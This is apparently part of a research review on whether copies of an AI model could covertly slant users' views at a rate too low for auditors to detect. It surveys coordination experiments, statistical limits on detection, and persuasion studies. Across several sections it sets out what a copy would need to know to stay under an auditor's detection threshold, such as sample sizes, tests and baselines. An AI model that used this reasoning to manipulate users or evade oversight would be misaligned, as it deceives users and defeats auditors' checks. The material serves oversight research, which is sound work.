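Fourteen of the twenty defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Another defector, Scott Buresh, felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He guessed that he was typical, so he expected six or seven people to cooperate, and six did.

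Copies of one model have much more reason than Hofstadter's friends to assume that the others think as they do, and Buresh's method should work better for them too. The argument can still fail if a copy has slight doubts about the rest. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other players has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. With a million other players, that threshold falls to about two in a million. A hidden policy would have a similar weakness if one conspicuous copy could expose it.

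### Options that stand out

In many situations, reasoning alone does not single out an answer. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately name the same number between 1 and 100. If they chose at random, they would match only 1% of the time, but in practice people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An option that people choose because it stands out, when they have to match each other without communicating, is now called a focal point or Schelling point.

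*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied focal points in experiments with pure coordination games, where every way of matching pays the same, so the payoffs give no guidance. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested two explanations of how people coordinate in such games. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players guess which option others are drawn to before reflecting, and respond to that guess. In team reasoning, players ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. One of the paper's two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

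Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, favour the second explanation, because standard game theory cannot explain why people choose the outcome that is best for all of them, even when they have a common interest. Like the driver's planning in the bar, team reasoning starts by choosing for everyone at once.

Researchers measure success in these games with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group made the same choice. If n players choose among several options and m_j of them choose option j, then:

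CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten copies choose among five options, and six pick the first, three the second and one the third. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9), or 0.4. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2. Random choice would give about 1, and perfect agreement would give 5.

### How well language models match each other

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, ran games of this kind on more than 20 models. They used 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came in three versions. In "pick", the player chose an option. In "guess", the player tried to predict a partner's choice, and in "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option. For the models, the partner was another language model. Each model answered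 each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. In the "pick" version, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their advantage shrank in the other two versions, and people in Nottingham were clearly better than the models at those. The table gives the normalised index within two of the families, averaged over the questions.

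| City and version | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched each other little better than chance when they picked an option without trying to match, and much better when they tried. Trying to match improved the models' scores far less. Llama models that weren't trying matched each other slightly more often than people who were. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, and little of it from thinking about a partner.

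Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated substantially better because their answers were less diverse. They write that people still did better in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", but people's averages in the table are worse than Llama's under both.

These families contain models with different weights, so the experiment did not measure how often copies of a single model match. But for any two models, the average rate at which copies of the same model match is at least as high as the rate at which a copy of one matches a copy of the other. If one model picks option j with probability p_j and the other with probability q_j, two copies of the first match with probability Σp_j², two copies of the second with probability Σq_j², and one copy of each with probability Σp_jq_j. For example, if one model chooses heads 80% of the time and the other 40%, two copies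 of the first match 68% of the time, two copies of the second 52%, and one copy of each 44%.

In a small informal test, five models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) answered 75 short prompts, with instructions to give exactly the answer that the others would give. A model scored one point for each of the other four that matched it. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 points per prompt, and Gemini did worst, with 1.64. On average, two models gave the same answer on about 43% of the prompts, although they could write anything. They all named Paris as a capital in Europe and, more surprisingly, all answered "pond" when the prompt was a minor lake. They agreed less often on open-ended prompts, and even the prompt "an island" did not get the same answer from all five.

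### When models miss what stands out

The failures Aharon and colleagues report show what the models' agreement depends on. When the options were five times of the week, people trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when they picked or guessed, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. When the prizes included money, chocolate and nothing, people chose money and matched about 87% of the time, while the models often chose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time.

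Some of these choices would fail only with a human partner. If every copy of a model chooses 1979 because it is prime, the copies coordinate perfectly. Mixed groups coordinated less well than people alone. Under "coordinate", combining people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B lowered the normalised index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

On other questions, the models failed to match even each other. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they tended to choose whichever came first. Copies with this habit always agree if they see the same list, but disagree if their lists begin differently, even though they have the same weights and follow the same rule.

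One extra sentence in the prompt could restore agreement. When Aharon and colleagues asked the models to answer as someone from Nottingham would, the models chose Saturday night in nearly all cases. That instruction did not help with the five places, but when the prompt asked for the most different option, almost every answer was Ontario, the only place outside the United States. Real users supply no such common hint, although many copies receive the same standing instructions from the company that runs a product.

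More reasoning did not improve coordination, and it sometimes made coordination worse in GPT-oss, which lets the user set how long the model reasons before it answers. The larger GPT-oss model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. When the prompt stressed Nottingham's culture, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league, instead of 2000. Longer reasoning gives a copy more ways to reach a clever answer that the other copies do not reach.

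Model size mattered more in a second game, where two players on a board separately decide which of them gets each disc. Both lose if they disagree about a disc. Aharon and colleagues paired models with recorded human choices and found that GPT-oss-120B caused fewer conflicts than the smaller GPT-oss-20B. The larger model played much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player. The players must take different discs, and they can use their positions on the board to divide them, as numbered letters would let players coordinate in the Platonia dilemma.

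Most of these results come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, so stronger models may do better. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models on the questions, but on a smaller scale.

### Agreeing on a rate that nobody has named

The games make coordination easier than it would be in ordinary use. In the "guess" and "coordinate" versions, the prompt mentions a partner, lists the options and offers a reward for matching. A copy answering a user's question about nuclear power gets no such prompt. To join a deliberate scheme, it would have to think of the scheme unprompted, then choose the same subject and direction as the other copies and a rate compatible with theirs. People and programs that meet repeatedly can form conventions for these choices, but stateless copies that never interact cannot.

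Direction is the easier part of the policy for copies to agree on. There are usually only a few sides to take, and a model that consistently prefers one of them will push the same way in most conversations. The coordination index (CI), the probability that two copies choose the same side, shows how much influence would be lost to disagreement. With two sides and many copies, a fraction √(2 × CI − 1) of the influence remains after opposing pushes cancel. If two copies choose the same side 68% of the time, 60% of the influence remains.

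A rate is harder to coordinate on because it can take any value in a continuous range. One in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand are all round numbers, so none stands out. Searching for focal points helped little in a similar case, when Aharon and colleagues asked models to predict where missing hikers had ended up. Across all 65 incidents, the best prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where another model classified the hiker as having ended up near an obvious feature, such as a trail junction, the prompt reduced the average error of 2,580 metres by 170 metres.

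Copies do not have to choose exactly the same rate, as they would have to with a word or a number, but the higher rates account for most of the total. If a third of the copies chose each of those three rates, the average would be 0.37%, nearly four times the middle rate. A minority of copies with high rates could therefore push the total over a detection threshold, even if the rest chose rates meant to keep it below.

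None of these experiments tested whether copies can agree on a rate of influence. The closest was the "pick" version, in which models gave similar answers without being asked to coordinate, so copies could plausibly share a bias without planning to. Their shared weights could also give them the same rate of influence, but it would be whatever rate training happened to produce, which might not be below an auditor's detection threshold.

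## Can a copy without memory know a safe rate and hold to it?

Copies without memory can still produce a predictable total influence. Working out which total would be safe is much harder for them, because most of the relevant facts lie outside any single conversation.

### A steady total without counting

Suppose 10 million independent conversations take place, and in each one there is a 0.1% chance that the assistant tries to influence the user. The number of attempts then varies in the same way as the number of heads in 10 million tosses of a very biased coin:

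expected number = N × p = 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p)) ≈ 100

In 95% of cases, the total will lie between about 9,800 and 10,200. The total is this predictable without any copy keeping count, because the chance variations of so many conversations almost cancel. With only 10,000 conversations, the expected number would be 10 and the standard deviation about 3, so the total could easily be 30% too high or too low.

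*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. If an assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something in each conversation, the chance that it never does it in 10 million conversations is about 1 in 22,000.

The total stays steady only if the number of conversations stays constant. If usage doubles, the expected number of attempts doubles to 20,000, but under the square-root law the safe number rises by only about 41%. The conversations also have to be independent. If the assistant slants its answers whenever users ask about reactor accidents, one accident in the news could produce thousands of slanted answers in a day.

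### What a copy would have to know

To choose a rate that keeps the total just below detection, a copy would need to know at least the following:

- How many answers the auditor pools. A rate that escapes a test of 10,000 answers may be obvious in 10 million.
- Which test the auditor uses. A count of favourable answers and a search for invented quotations have very different detection thresholds.
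- How noisy the test is, and how well the auditor knows the baseline.
- How much one attempt changes a user. Without this, a copy cannot tell whether the total would matter, or whether a survey of users would reveal it even if the answers looked normal.
- Whether other models lean the same way. If five equally popular assistants all favour nuclear power, a survey of the public measures their combined effect. But an auditor who uses four of them as the baseline would find nothing unusual about the fifth.

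Under the square-root law, the safe share of slanted conversations is proportional to 1/√N, so a copy whose estimate of N is off by a factor of 100 will misjudge the safe share by a factor of 10. In the example with 5.2 billion conversations a year, the detection threshold was about one slanted conversation in 29,000. Copies that believed there were only 52 million would slant one in 2,900, and the auditor would almost certainly detect the slant. Copies that believed there were 520 billion would slant one in 290,000. Their chance of detection would be about 8%, but their yearly influence would fall from the equivalent of 3,600 people to 360.

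Misjudging how well the auditor knows the baseline can matter even more, since an uncertain baseline can let more than 170 times as many changed answers go unnoticed. A copy can't tell from a user's question how certain the auditor's baseline is.

Some of the missing facts are public. A model may have read user numbers and descriptions of audits during training, and a copy with web search can look for newer information. But figures from training go out of date, and auditors have good reason to keep their sample sizes and scoring rules private. Copies with the same weights would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors would not average out.

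### Two theorems about what the sender doesn't know

In the theory of hidden messages, a sender's ignorance can lower the safe total by more than a constant factor. One theorem compares hiding data in a batch of known size with hiding it in an endless stream. The safe total grows more slowly than the number of files in both cases, and strictly more slowly in the stream than in the batch.

The evidence from each file is roughly proportional to the square of the amount hidden in it. In a batch of n files, the sender can hide 1/√n in each. The evidence then adds up to n × 1/n = 1, and the hidden total is √n. An endless stream has no fixed n, so the sender might instead hide 1/√i in the i-th file. The evidence then adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so detection eventually becomes certain. To keep the evidence bounded forever, the amounts have to shrink faster than this,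 and the hidden total then grows more slowly than √n.

A sender who works through a stream at least knows how far along it is. A stateless copy may know the date, but it does not know whether it is serving the thousandth conversation or the billionth, so it has little basis for lowering its rate as the total grows. If the rate stays constant, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of conversations. As Ker told a seminar in 2010, earlier theoretical work had concluded that the chance of missing data hidden at a fixed rate falls to zero exponentially fast. He asked, "If fixed-rate embedding leads to certain detection, why do it?" (He also warned that the statistical models of pictures behind that work were very inaccurate.)

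The other theorem concerns a sender who doesn't know how much noise the listener faces. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* shows that the sender can safely transmit on the order of √n bits only if it knows some minimum level for that noise. Otherwise the safe amount has to grow more slowly than √n. Detection depends on the signal's strength relative to the noise, so a sender without a known minimum must keep weakening its signal until it would be safe at any noise level. The sender can therefore safely send less when it is uncertain about the noise, although it benefits when the listener is uncertain.

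A radio transmitter rarely knows nothing about the receiver's noise, because even the best available receiver has some thermal noise. Similarly, an auditor who counts sampled answers always faces some chance variation in the sample. But a developer can remove much of that variation by reading the model's output probabilities directly, so a copy could not rely on it.

Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, examined how sharp the limit is by letting the signal-to-noise ratio shrink as n^(−τ), where a larger τ means a faster decrease. If τ is above 1/2, the listener's best possible test becomes no better than guessing as n grows. If τ is below 1/2, the listener's errors vanish at a rate of about e^(−n^(1−2τ)/4). A sender who weakens the signal even slightly too slowly is therefore eventually detected, and so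 is one who keeps a constant rate, since that doesn't weaken the signal at all.

### What feedback would add

A person running a covert campaign could stop after hearing of an investigation. A stateless copy has no information about whether earlier attempts worked or how much evidence has built up, unless that information is in stored records or its current input.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tests how well groups reach a combined total when they do get feedback. In the game it uses, Group Binary Search, each player submits a number without seeing the others', and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players get the same feedback, which is either directional ("too high" or "too low") or numerical ("too high by 25"). The game ends when the group hits the target or after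 15 rounds.

The researchers ran 18 sessions of ten games each, with groups of 2 to 17 players. They used the same group sizes and targets as Roberts and Goldstone's earlier experiment with people. The table shows the average number of rounds per game for people and for two of the models, which reasoned before each guess. An unsolved game counts as 15 rounds.

| Players and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Llama 3.3 |
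|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, numerical | 4.34 | 5.02 | 10.34 |
| 2–3, directional | 9.29 | 6.65 | 7.21 |
| 4–7, numerical | 8.72 | 8.40 | 14.64 |
| 4–7, directional | 10.84 | 10.48 | 10.00 |
| 10–17, numerical | 11.05 | 12.00 | 14.75 |
| 10–17, directional | 12.85 | 12.60 | 14.10 |

Numerical feedback helped people in groups of every size, and in the smallest groups it more than halved the number of rounds. The models benefited much less consistently, and Llama did worse with it. But with directional feedback, models in small and medium groups were often faster than people in groups of the same size.

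The main problem with numerical feedback was that the models overreacted to it. If the sum was 10 too high, people lowered it by about 7.7 on average, while the models lowered it by about 13.9 and overshot the target. Players that run on the same model are especially prone to this because they receive the same feedback and often respond alike. If three copies are told that the sum is 30 too high and each subtracts 30, the next sum is 60 too low. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not improve performance.

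People also divided the work better than the models did. In large-group games with numerical feedback, 19% of human players kept the same number throughout a game, so fewer players had to coordinate. No model did this. People got faster over repeated games, while the models mostly did not.

Copies that adjusted a rate would have an easier task in one respect. If they learned that their total was twice the safe level, each could halve its own rate without knowing how many others there were. But someone would have to give them that feedback. The experiment had no condition without feedback. The closest equivalent was the opening round of a session, and a stateless copy makes every guess as if it were in that round.

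### Acting at a stated probability

Even if a copy knew the right rate, that knowledge alone would not make it act at that rate. A language model picks its words partly at random, so to take an action 30% of the time, it has to give the text that leads to the action a total probability of 30%.

Early models often failed completely at choosing at random. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) asked several models to flip a coin, and Llama-3 answered "heads" all 660 times at ordinary settings for randomness. When people imagine a series of coin flips, they start with heads more than 80% of the time, which is a milder form of the same bias.

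Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for a 0 or a 1, with the stated probability of a 1 ranging from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Averaged over four wordings of the request, each model missed the stated probability by about 20 points. Llama 3.1 was good at judging whether computer-generated flips matched a given probability, and much better at this than at producing matching flips itself. Rewording the request halved Llama's error at best, and longer reasoning did not reliably help the other models.

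Newer models still struggle to choose at random with specified probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, and explicitly told them to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will target the server inspected least often. This attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the three models.

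*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) includes 448 tasks of this kind and uses a statistical test to check whether a model's answers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. With reasoning switched off and 100 answers per task, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. The best model passed 33%. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98%. Samples of 500 or 1,000 answers revealed more errors, as expected from pooled tests.

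Models keep closer to a target rate when they can see their earlier choices. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier choices, it came reasonably close to choosing every digit equally often, because it could see which digits it had chosen too rarely. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared samples that a model wrote in one batch with samples from separate requests, which are what stateless copies receive. The median model passed 7% of the tests in a batch, but 10 of the 11 models passed none with separate requests.

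Prompts can compensate for much of this. Xiao and colleagues used verbalized rejection sampling, in which a program draws a random 0 or 1 and the model decides whether to accept it. This cut Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and base their choice on it, which reduced the error in 24 of 25 comparisons. Both methods need an instruction that ordinary users would have no reason to give.

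Most of these experiments used probabilities far above one in a thousand, so they provide little evidence about very rare actions. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some recent models could keep to very low rates when told the rate, but that all of them failed when they had to work out the rate themselves without help. Not knowing the rate therefore looks like a more lasting obstacle than the difficulty of randomising, which is likely to shrink as models improve.

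Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues reduced that difficulty by training 12 models to draw numbers from stated distributions (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, 2026). The typical error on unfamiliar distributions fell by a factor of two to four, but some of the models became worse at arithmetic.

### A rate that training has already set

All these experiments test whether a model can randomise on purpose. A shared bias does not require that ability, because training can fix how often a model does something without the model aiming for a particular rate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct picked the name "Avery" 40 times as often as one would expect in the US. The paper also reports that models told the probability of a biased coin can repeat it correctly and still fail to match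 it. So a model can be bad at matching a stated rate but have a very stable rate of its own.

Training can change such a rate a lot. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit and measured the probability it gave to each of the ten. Every digit had between 5% and 14% before the later stages of training, but afterwards a single digit had 66%. Maini and colleagues trained a different Qwen model to keep its previous number in Group Binary Search, and it went from doing so in almost no rounds to doing so in nearly all of them. Groups often did best partway through training, when players kept their number only some of the time.

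Copies hold to a trained rate automatically, and the developer's testing could push that rate below a detection threshold. If the developer finds large biases and trains them away, the remaining biases will tend to be too small for its tests to detect, even though no copy knows about the tests.

A bias that survives in this way may escape similar tests, but a larger test could still detect it. Suppose the developer checks 1.55 million answers. That check would miss a bias of 0.1 percentage points about one time in five. In 5.2 billion answers, the same bias would lie about 144 standard errors above a known baseline, far too many to attribute to chance.

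Better methods can also find a rare behaviour with fewer answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, then correct the estimate for that shift. This gives more reliable estimates than drawing answers at random with the same effort. A rate fixed in the weights stays the same until the developer retrains the model, even as auditors' methods improve.

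## Does rare, covert persuasion move users, and do they notice?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test so far of rare, covert persuasion. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income (UBI, a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot changed opinions very slightly, and users became a little more suspicious of it.

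### An experiment in everyday use

Most earlier studies of chatbot persuasion paid people to discuss a chosen political subject with a model instructed to change their minds. These studies measure how persuasive a chatbot is in a persuasive conversation, but they can't show how often such conversations would happen when people use the chatbot for their own purposes.

Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations like those of commercial products. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For the first four weeks everyone used an ordinary assistant, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

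- The covert group (1,422 people) spent eight weeks with an assistant that had a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view on UBI.
- The control group (1,106 people) kept the unmodified assistant.
- The overt group (632 people) also kept the unmodified assistant, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot plainly set out to change their view on UBI.

The confidential instruction was for the model to bring up UBI only where it fitted, such as in a conversation about jobs, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

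The researchers chose universal basic income, on which persuasion should be fairly easy. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it connects to everyday matters such as work and money.

### How rarely the subject came up

Even so, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or about two conversations per person in eight weeks, although this rate is 34 times that of the assistant that slants one conversation in a thousand. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention.

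The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see one. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had, so for all three groups they added an economic news story to the platform's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Velez and colleagues estimate that without these additions the assistant would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

Some mentions also contained little persuasion. The assistant argued for its assigned side at least once with only 44% of people in the covert group. When assigned to argue against UBI, it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubts.

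It would have had fewer opportunities on many other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Only about one conversation in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation.

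### How far opinions moved

The table compares eight weeks of covert persuasion with one overt conversation. Effects in standard deviations (SD) are relative to the ordinary spread of participants' answers.

| Change towards the chatbot's side, or in how users rated it | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
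| Support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rating of "trying to persuade" | 0.128 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rating of "felt biased" | 0.120 SD | 1.28 SD |

The effect of covert persuasion on opinion is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed a detectable effect. For the hypothetical vote, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and every other answer as a no. The estimated effect on the vote is 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could easily be chance.

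The comparison favours the overt conversation in one respect, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while many in the covert group had last seen an argument about UBI days or weeks before. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small, so the experiment can't show how long the overt effect would have lasted.

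### The effect on people who saw an argument

The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole covert group, including everyone with whom the assistant never argued. To estimate the effect on the others, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the share of people the instruction had reached. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points:

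effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Their own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD. The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through these persuasive conversations.

If a covert persuasive conversation had worked as well as the overt one, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was about a fifth of that, so rarity explains a factor of about two in the gap between covert and overt persuasion, and the weakness of the message explains a factor of about five. The weakness is not very surprising, since the sentences naming UBI in a typical covert conversation that raised it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one.

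The experiment found no larger effect from greater exposure. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations with the instruction switched on, to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the opinions of the more exposed third moved no further. However, if every persuasive conversation moved opinions by the same amount, these two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too small a difference for this experiment to rule out.

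The covert group shifted by an average of a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale, or roughly 1 point per persuasive conversation. The 2 points assumed in the nuclear power example were not far off for a single conversation. The example's other assumption, that every shift lasts and adds up in full, looks much too generous.

A pilot study on the same platform shows how quickly such shifts can fade. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD while the instruction was active. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction it was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero. If shifts fade like this, the total influence of a low-rate policy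 levels off instead of growing from year to year.

The pilot also suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle to persuasion. When the subject was certain to come up, an assistant that hid its aim moved people about half as far as the overt conversation did, although the two conversations were about different subjects.

### What users noticed

In the final survey, people in the covert group agreed more strongly than the control group that the assistant was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). The first difference is about the same as if one person in eight had moved their answer up one step on the five-point scale.

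Their willingness to recommend the platform fell by 0.113 SD, and so did their willingness to keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not change detectably. But participants were paid to use the platform regularly, so the experiment was a poor test of whether suspicious users would leave.

Users' suspicion of the assistant changed almost four times as much as their opinions. But the suspicion questions did not mention UBI, so the answers don't show whether anyone worked out what the assistant was promoting. People may change their impression of a new product more easily than their view of an economic policy, even one they have thought little about. The consent form also told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which ordinary users would not expect. Velez and colleagues added the suspicion questions partway through the experiment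 and treat the results as exploratory.

Even with these doubts, the result counts against a policy that depends on being too faint to notice. The covert assistant aroused about a twelfth as much suspicion as the overt one, measured by the "trying to persuade" rating, but had only about a tenth of the effect on opinion. Suspicion and influence fell by similar factors, so the assistant gained little from being discreet. An auditor might need fewer participants to detect a problem by surveying users about suspicion than by surveying them about their opinions.

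A more forceful assistant would presumably have influenced people more and aroused more suspicion. In May 2025, users noticed without any statistical test that the chatbot Grok was inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### An operator's instruction, not the model's aim

The models in this experiment argued about UBI on instruction from the operator, whoever runs the product and writes the model's standing instructions. The same two models argued for UBI with some users and against it with others, depending on which version of the instruction they had. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a model would do this of its own accord.

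It does show how people react to occasional slanted remarks. Users can't tell whether an instruction or the model's training produced a remark, so they should react similarly to a shared bias that produces similar remarks at a similar rate.

Velez and colleagues describe limits in both directions. Several features probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be:

- UBI is a subject on which opinions should be easy to move. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.
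- The payments and the added economic topics created more openings than ordinary use would.

Other features may have made the assistant less persuasive than a determined company's could be:

- The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources.
- Participants had used the platform for only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew that they were in a study.

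A company could also promote left-wing or right-wing views in general instead of a position on one issue. This would give it far more opportunities to persuade users, but Velez and colleagues point out that it would also change answers on many subjects, giving auditors more chances to detect it.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

Covert steering has worked much better when people ask for help with a choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in PNAS in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. In the preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants consulted one of three advisers built on GPT-4o. Some scenarios involved purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others involved emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

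Each scenario offered four options, one clearly the most suitable. The other three, such as a cheap tracker with a costly subscription, were harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser for at least ten turns. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden objective of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

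Talking to either steering adviser made participants' odds of rating the hidden option above the best one 5 to 8 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 5 would raise a 20% chance to about 56%. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version, puts the shifts at up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

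Most participants still called the steering advisers helpful. For purchases, the two steering advisers were rated helpful by 87% and 79% of participants, compared with 97.5% for the honest one. A company that saw only the 87% might think its product was fine, because the drop is visible only in comparison with the honest adviser. For emotional problems, one steering adviser scored 86.5%, almost the same as the honest adviser's 87%. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked.

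These effects are far larger than any in the UBI experiment, but the choices were hypothetical. Participants had nothing to lose by preferring a bad fitness tracker, and the products had no brand names or reputations that they could weigh against the advice.

Manipulated advice can also make people less accurate on decisions that have a known right answer. In *The Illusion of Choice*, which used an artificial task, a model drew on tampered sources and had instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. The accuracy of people who relied on it fell by up to 50 percentage points.

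### Suggestions that people write into their own text

Biased writing assistants are closer to everyday use, because the user is busy with another task. In the first large study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had more than 1,500 people write about social media, some with an assistant that favoured one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most did not notice the bias. Their answers in a later survey also moved towards the assistant's view.

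*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026.

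Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that writing with biased suggestions shifted attitudes more than reading pre-written arguments did. This may be because users end up writing the biased view themselves, which can change what people believe, according to earlier psychological research.

Telling people about the autocomplete's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it.

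These results are consistent with the rise in suspicion that Velez and colleagues found, because a group's average suspicion can rise even if most of its members notice nothing. The setting probably matters too, since a remark about UBI is slightly out of place in a conversation about a household budget, while a suggested sentence is what a writer expects the assistant to provide.

### Why advice on a decision may differ from passing remarks

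The most obvious difference is that someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening and can spend the whole conversation on the choice. It can also decide which features to compare and which drawbacks to leave out.

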